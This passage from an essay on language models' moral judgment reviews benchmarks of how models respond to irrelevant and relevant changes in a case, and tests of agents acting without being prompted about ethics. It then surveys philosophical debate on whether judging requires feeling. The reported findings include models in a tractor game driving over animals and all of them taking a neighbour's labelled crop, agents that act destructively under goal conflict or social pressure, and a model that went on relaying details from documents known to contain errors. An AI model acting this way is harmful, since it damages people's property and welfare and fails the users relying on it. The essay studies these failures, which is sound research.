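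The floor does not rule out a program that just copies out the story sentence by sentence. The clean Patel story has five sentences and the noisy one has eight. Nearly every clean sentence has a perfect match in the noisy version, so the score in that direction is close to 1. In the other direction, if the three extra sentences each scored 0.5, the average would be about (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 ≈ 0.81. Unrelated stories have few sentences in common, so the program's floor would be low, and it would pass comfortably without selecting anything.

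The models did not simply copy, but the program shows that a model can exceed the floor just by staying on the subject of a family and its older relatives. A better standard would be how similar a model's lists are when it reads the same clean case twice. A similarity of 0.86 would mean the noise had changed almost nothing, while 0.97 would mean it had changed a good deal. Kilov and colleagues collected three answers to every version, but they merged them and do not report this comparison.

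*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. 7.5% of the verdicts changed after small edits to the posts, such as different weather. But the models' verdicts also changed on 4 to 13% of posts when the same text was run again, so the edits may have had almost no effect of their own.

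Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, well outside that range. This is not clearly a mistake, because a sensible reader may discount what people say about their own quarrels.

In MORPH-1K, too, the vignette's author has already picked out much of what matters. GPT-5.4 was instructed to keep the existing wording when it added irrelevant details, so every loaded word remained. The noisy Patel story still ends with the question of whether respect for family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean revising old roles. The researchers had also favoured the cases whose wording most clearly expressed the intended moral themes. The prompt's request for the "morally relevant features in the following story" directs the model to look for moral features and, when an emotional text comes first, to look for them in the story that follows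 it.

A model can do all this by ignoring the clock and the spoon. The cat-rescue volunteer's case is harder because a model has to notice, without being told, that thin children in threadbare clothes may need help. This difference helps reconcile the pessimistic and optimistic results, since the newer models are better but also had an easier task. Even so, MORPH-1K is good evidence that current models can keep track of the moral content of a clearly written case despite distracting material.

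Some of the details added as noise may also have been relevant. As a nurse, Anika might know better than her father what the relatives need, or she might have less time to provide it. A model that mentioned her job for either reason would lose points. Two experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant, but they checked only 30 cases.

### Changing what matters as well

A system that never changes its answer passes every invariance test. A paired test catches it by changing relevant details too, as May and colleagues proposed. A simple score for such a test would be

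D = P(verdict changes | relevant change) − P(verdict changes | irrelevant change)

A model that never changes its verdict scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that changes it whenever the text changes scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model gets a D of 1 only if it changes its verdict for every relevant change and for no irrelevant one. In the Patel case, the clock should make no difference, but it should matter if the women who do the unpaid work say they want to carry on. A fuller test would also check that the verdict moves in the right direction.

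Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how models respond to changes that influence people. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a family member. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

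The benefits usually affected the models most. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness affected respondents most (12 points), followed by suffering (11) and benefits (8). Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

This test shows whether models respond to context as people do, which may differ from how they should respond. Many philosophers think that parents may do more for their own child than for a stranger, but few think a judge may favour her own child in court. A vivid description of screams may reveal how bad the suffering is, or it may only make the same suffering more upsetting to read about. Researchers who build paired tests have to decide such questions before they can score a response, and they will get the clearest results from changes that almost everyone agrees are relevant or irrelevant.

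*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* comes closest to a full paired test, and it also tests how models act. Nine models played agents in three situations. In one, a technical-support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of the cost. The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. For the upgrade, the levels ranged from a trivial extra fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

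The models mostly responded sensibly to seriousness. Averaged over the wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, choices moved steadily in one direction or stayed much the same.

However, the wording sometimes mattered as much as the money. For eight of the nine models, rewording the situation changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points at at least one level of seriousness. The largest difference was 99 points, so that model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. These are the worst results for each model, and the researchers chose situations in which both options were defensible, so a small influence could change the model's choice.

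The researchers also tested whether the models noticed when new information settled the matter. In a case about a bank's data policy, the legal team told the agent that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still insisted on giving the details from the documents. It favoured openness so consistently that it would have done well on a test that changed only the wording.

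### When nobody mentions the moral question

In most of these tests, the prompt asks for a moral judgement or makes the conflict obvious. Requests to an assistant at work usually do neither. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with tools to search for trips and buy tickets. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The options included a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, along with flamenco and cathedral tours.

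An agent that chose at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time, averaged over the 13 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harm 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with the lowest at 19%. Random choice is a misleading standard, though, because the researchers made the harmful option the best match for each request, so an agent that only tried to please the customer would score well below 65%.

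When the prompt described the travel company as one that cares about "the people, animals, and places" on a trip, every model avoided harm more often, by between 17 and 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 94% of the time. Many of the models could evidently recognise a trip that was bad for animals, but gave this little weight until the prompt mentioned animals.

Without that prompt, public controversy seems to have partly determined what the models noticed. On average, they avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. They tended to avoid an activity more often if its effects on animals had received more public attention (a rank correlation of 0.58), although 13 scenarios are too few to be sure of the pattern. We would expect this of a model that had learned what matters from what people write about.

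*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a tractor-driving game in which the animals are impossible to overlook. Nine models had to bring in a corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the prompt named the animal, then offered a choice between driving over it without penalty and going around it, which usually used two units of fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls.

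When the instructions said that the models' crew would be scored partly on morality, without saying what that meant, five of the six models that reasoned before answering drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, each of the six drove over at least 84%. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed a pig in both versions, but its reasoning described the pig as a living creature when the line was included and as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when it was not.

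Clutter in the instructions also changed what the models did. Adding four points about driving the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%, and the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 4% to 39%. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect, so prompt length was not the cause. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the driving instructions made the models act more like machine operators and less like moral agents. MORPH-1K measures only what models list, so it could not have detected this change in behaviour.

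These results come from a simple game, and some models reasoned that no real animal would suffer. But other tests of agents have found similar results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models which do well on tests of judgement can still act destructively as agents when their goals conflict or they face social pressure.

The tractor game included another moral question. Each time the models chose which corn to harvest, the list included a neighbour's crop, clearly labelled. The game didn't stop the tractor at the neighbour's fence and offer an alternative, as it did for every pig. Every model took some of the neighbour's corn, and the line about morality made no significant difference to how much they took.

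## Does a system have to feel in order to judge?

A farmhand who strips a neighbour's field might feel a pang of guilt while climbing back over the fence, and only then admit that the corn belonged to someone else. Some philosophers think that a machine incapable of such a pang could never judge the theft properly, however good its training. This could mean at least three things:

| Claim | What a system without feeling would get wrong about the gripped child | What bears on the claim |
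|---|---|---|
| Feeling is needed to detect what matters | It would overlook the child's pain | Mostly tests of behaviour |
| Feeling is needed to understand why it matters | It might notice the pain but not grasp why pain counts against the grip | Tests, and a theory of understanding |
| Feeling is needed to be a moral agent | It might judge correctly but could not act for moral reasons or answer for its actions | Mostly a theory of agency and responsibility |

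Someone can notice a fact without giving it any weight. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines Aleks, who can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. Aleks might notice that the short way would injure someone but not count this as a reason to take the longer one. Someone else might know that causing pain is a reason against an act, but fail to notice the pain because they are bad at reading faces.

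In this debate, "feeling" means conscious experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler distinguishes it from having information available for memory and reasoning, which a machine could have without ever feeling pain.

### Noticing the pain

People often notice what matters through their feelings. A passer-by may wince at a child's scream before thinking about it. Hutton argues that emotions direct attention, and Semler accepts that people without feelings might struggle to spot moral problems and act in time.

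However, feelings are not the only way to learn that someone is suffering. Semler points out that people can also hear about it from someone else or reason from a description. An inspector may discover from a hospital's records that nurses ignored a patient's pain, and feel nothing while reading them.

Networks can get much of this information, since they can predict how people feel about pictures. They may still ignore what they detect, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the pig in front of its tractor when its instructions left out the line about morality. Adding that line cannot have changed whether the model can feel, so an inability to feel does not explain the difference in its behaviour.

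### What psychopathy shows

People with psychopathy tend to have little empathy, guilt or remorse, so they provide a partial test of whether detecting wrongs requires feeling. Psychologists have given them the moral/conventional task, described in *Psychopaths and blame*, which tests whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Children as young as three make this distinction, saying that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says.

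In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that a small sample of psychopaths did not reliably distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. One explanation is that people who do not empathise with victims fail to see suffering as a reason against an act even when an authority permits it.

But the psychopaths, surprisingly, tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. They did not make the opposite mistake of treating hair-pulling as merely a breach of classroom rules. People who can't tell the two kinds of wrong apart might answer this way, but so might prisoners who hope to look reformed.

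In 2012, Aharoni and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation. They gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which makes it harder to create a good impression by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

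Studies using moral dilemmas have produced conflicting results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits had more effect on what people would choose to do than on what they judged acceptable. This suggests that the problem is motivation. *Rational, emotional, or both* found that four components of psychopathy had contrasting associations with moral decisions. This may explain some of the conflict, because two groups with the same total score could differ in their components and so answer differently.

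Standard dilemmas may also miss a problem with detection. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles, so people can answer them without responding to anyone's distress. When the researchers asked about emotional distress and physical harm separately, psychopathy did affect people's judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

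Psychopathy is better evidence that feelings help to motivate people than that people need feelings to recognise wrongs. Even the link with motivation is uncertain, because research cited by Railton shows that psychopaths also have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves. A machine without feelings would not necessarily have these deficits.

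### What brain damage shows

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the middle of the forehead, helps process emotion. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with damage there usually judge moral dilemmas as other people do. They differ in cases like Footbridge, in which someone must seriously harm a person with their own hands. In these cases, the patients are more willing than other people to kill one person to save several, and they decide faster.

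Researchers can measure emotional responses to these dilemmas through small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger responses are less willing to endorse the harm, while the patients show no such response before endorsing it. The review concludes that emotions seem to cause at least some moral judgements.

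The patients may have detected everything relevant. They know that the push would kill the man, but this knowledge seems to have less influence on their answers. Their judgement is not necessarily worse, because a utilitarian would give the same answer.

The patients do seem to miss something when they judge attempted or accidental harm. Their judgments are abnormal because they tend to focus on outcomes and neglect intentions. In the pavement example, they might judge an abductor too leniently if the victim escaped unhurt. But the first review suggests that they have trouble considering anything removed from what they currently perceive, which may be a problem with imagination as much as with feeling.

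The damage does not simply remove emotion either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or reject the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Rejecting £2 out of £10 means giving up £2, so a player who felt no resentment would presumably accept. Yet *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people. It also notes that the game involves real money, whereas people facing the dilemmas only judge what someone ought to do.

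Both the patients and people with psychopathy still have some feeling. Someone injured as an adult has also had years of ordinary pain and sympathy to learn from. We can therefore learn little from these studies about what a system that had never felt anything could understand.

### What a feeling does

A feeling has effects that a machine might reproduce. Railton explains that psychologists use "affect" to mean a capacity to combine many kinds of information and then redirect attention, memory, motivation and readiness to act all at once, not just a state of being stirred up. A woman who hears the child scream stops thinking about lunch, looks for the cause, remembers that buses come fast round that corner and gets ready to run. Railton suggests engineers may want to copy this function.

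Language models may already have part of what emotion does. Anthropic's researchers found emotion vectors in Claude that respond to danger and can change what the model does. The experiments did not show that these vectors also redirect the rest of the model's processing, or that the model experiences anything.

If affect matters for its function, the brain-damaged patients may judge differently because this coordination has broken down. A machine that achieved the same coordination without conscious feeling might then judge as most people do.

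Railton makes a similar point about empathy. People often understand one another by imagining themselves in the other person's position. An artificial system could instead model someone's inner state from their behaviour, without reliving their experience, and then give weight to their goals when comparing possible actions.

He compares this with translating "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" A system could choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgia, even if fully grasping the line requires that feeling. It would need to represent what the sentence means and know enough about English usage to recognise the difference.

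The comparison is good support for the view that a system can detect ethically relevant features without feeling. It is less convincing as support for the view that the system can understand them, because someone could reply that the pang is the part of the poem the translator has missed. Railton claims only that the system could capture the essential meaning and enough of the usage.

### Does one have to have been hurt?

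Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that the missing part is essential to morality. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and apologise without feeling sympathy or remorse. Véliz compares algorithms to such creatures and argues that neither could be moral agents. The argument has three main premises:

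1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone, and must value their welfare.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do this.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.

Véliz thinks the second premise requires only some sense of pleasure and pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But a robot that has never felt pain would have no idea why someone wants it to get off their foot. It could step off, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to the person's reason.

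Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use whenever they think about someone else's pain. A system could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is usually wrong. This seems to be enough to know what one ought to do when someone's foot hurts.

Semler makes the idea of understanding more precise with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar but different case. Researchers can test all these abilities without knowing whether a system feels. A system that could explain why standing on someone's foot is wrong, then work out that it should not park a wheelchair on someone's fingers, would have much of what we ordinarily call understanding.

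Semler also questions how a little experience of pain could give people such a wide understanding. Someone does not understand depression just because they have been sad, and they may annoy a depressed friend by claiming to. People also judge that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what its pain is like.

These examples weaken Véliz's second premise but do not refute it. All the people in them have felt something, and they may have learned what "pain" means from their own pain before applying the word to octopuses. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible remains partly speculative.

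Experience might also help people judge how much a pain matters. A nurse with one dose of painkiller may remember having had a burn and a broken rib when deciding which patient needs it more. A system without such memories would have to rely on what patients say and do. It could learn from far more patients than the nurse, but it might have trouble, as the nurse would, with a baby or anyone else who cannot describe their pain.

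Véliz's second premise also concerns valuing. Véliz says that for a machine without feelings, values would be items on a list, perhaps with a number for their importance. The weight λ that the insurance seller gave to clients' interests is such a number. Semler answers that many philosophers define a desire by its role in producing action, whatever it feels like. Someone can want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for the pen. Perhaps a system could similarly want others to be well off.

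If valuing means having feelings about something, Véliz is right by definition. But if it means consistently protecting something, giving up other goals for it and noticing new threats to it, a system without feelings might value things, though a single number in a formula would not be nearly enough.

Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons, only program it. This is out of date as a description of behaviour, because a language model may change its recommendation when a user points out that following it would hurt someone. Véliz could reply that the user's sentence is just one more instruction. We could then ask whether the model gives way only to good reasons. If it drops its objection as soon as a user sounds annoyed, it has responded to pressure. Asking for evidence would be closer to responding to reasons.

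### Soldiers who do not care

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in a 2015 paper that weapons which choose their own targets cannot make moral judgements or act for the right reasons. A blog post about the paper, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their first argument:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if it is codifiable.
2. It is not codifiable.
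3. Therefore they cannot exercise moral judgement.

The post replies that a machine could learn from sample cases without anyone writing out the principles, so the first premise is doubtful. The networks that reverse their verdict when a feature's effect reverses are small examples of such learning. Semler adds that an objection to codes applies to only one way of building machines and does not show that judgement requires consciousness.

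Their second argument would apply even to a weapon that always chose the right target. They argue that anyone who kills in war should act for the right reasons, and that machines cannot act for reasons because they lack the mental states this requires. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but is unmoved by the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. Most of us would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war.

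Semler would reject the claim about mental states. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and can act on that belief by packing a passport. If a system can have beliefs and desires in this sense, it can help a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. Purves and colleagues would probably deny that it has the belief or the desire, but their objection then depends on a theory of mental states that many philosophers reject.

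The requirement to act for the right reasons is also hard to apply fairly. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always meet it, because some are angry or hate the enemy. The paper argues that weapons which cannot act for a wrong reason are preferable to troops who probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. People may also be uneasy about the sociopath because they fear he will murder someone when nobody is watching, which would be a reason to distrust him even if motives did not matter in themselves.

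The blog post compares a hypothetical human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement and picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, insisting on using the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on wrong targets. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection, so they do not defend an absolute ban.

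### Adam and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, focuses more on what ethics demands of a person than on what happens inside a machine. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life, but if it stops, his father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of ethics experts, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

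Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who sensibly uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage. Anyone could do that calculation for Brian, but Adam is being shallow because the decision is about his own father and any remorse afterwards will be his. The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A person who has had to make such a decision can say something helpful that would sound empty printed on a tea towel.

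Sparrow argues that machines cannot be moral. In his view, an ethical decision has to be a decision for someone who could later feel remorse about it, and we can credit a being with remorse only if we can tell real remorse from pretence. We do this with people through their faces, their bodies and the lives they share with us, and he argues that machines have no such faces, bodies or lives.

Adam's case shows that he cannot hand over his responsibility to the app, but he couldn't hand it over to a wise uncle either. The case doesn't show that the app is bad at detecting what matters. The app might remind Adam to ask what his father would have wanted, and Sparrow accepts that machines could offer the kind of help that books do. He also accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. Sparrow's conclusion is therefore compatible with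 machines having ethical sensitivity in Railton's sense.

The step about faces is the most doubtful. A completely paralysed woman could feel remorse even if nobody could see it. Sparrow might answer that she belongs to a community whose members normally show their feelings, and that we understand remorse through those members. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that we normally see emotions such as grief in people's faces rather than infer them from outward evidence. But this concerns what justifies us in attributing remorse, and a machine might have feelings that nobody was justified in attributing to it.

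### Is reliability enough?

If theories of feeling and agency are contested, we could judge machines by what they reliably do. Semler's view suggests this approach. On this view, a system would count as a moral agent if it could act intentionally, use moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, whether or not it felt anything.

A low error rate would not be enough. Suppose that of every 100 uniformed people a weapon encounters, 95 are legitimate targets and five are surrendering. A weapon that fires at everyone in uniform has an error rate of 5%, the same as the machine in the comparison with the soldier, but it attacks every person who surrenders.

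Véliz has a similar worry about proxies. A programmer might try to prevent suffering by telling a machine never to make anyone cry, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would still be responding to tears instead of to what matters morally. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't depend on whether the machine feels. A sympathetic person who can't bear to see a child cry can make the same mistake by letting the child skip an injection.

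Paired tests set a better standard because the system has to respond to the right features when circumstances change. The weapon should hold its fire when a soldier raises his hands, and the vaccinating machine should stop if the child turns out to be allergic. For Semler, responding to reasons includes being able to act differently if the reasons are different. A machine that met this standard in a wide range of unfamiliar cases would do much of what Purves and colleagues want from an agent that acts for the right reasons, though it might still lack the experience of being moved by those reasons.

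A system's reliability does not settle who should answer for its mistakes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots will sometimes err, so useful military robots need to recognise human blame and respond to it appropriately. A robot might respond by changing its conduct, which is one effect of guilt in people. But Véliz points out that locking up a robot would not punish it unless it valued its freedom, and fears that blaming machines would let the people who design and deploy them escape responsibility. That risk is a good reason to keep holding those people responsible, even if some machines also count as moral agents.

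### What if the machine does feel?

Véliz's third premise is that algorithms feel nothing. Véliz concedes that nobody can prove this, but says nobody can prove it of rocks either, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. Feelings may need a living body, with a heart that races and skin that sweats. Others think the right organisation would be enough, whatever the system is made of.

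When a person says that something hurts, we normally have good reason to believe it. The same statement from a language model is harder to interpret, because the model has learned from many human descriptions of pain and could produce such words whether or not it felt anything. Its emotion vectors show that some of its internal states do part of what emotions do, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for feeling an emotion.

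Engineers can test whether a system detects a child's pain without settling whether judging requires feeling. But if moral agency requires feeling, nobody can be sure whether a given machine is a moral agent until they know whether it feels. On Semler's view, they would not need to know whether it feels.

Evidence that a machine feels would not show that it judges well, either. People's feelings can mislead them, as when they feel disgust at things that harm nobody. A machine's experiences, if it had any, might also be unrelated to the case it was judging. For example, it might feel the same something like satisfaction whenever it completed a sentence, whether the sentence condemned the abductor or the rescuer.
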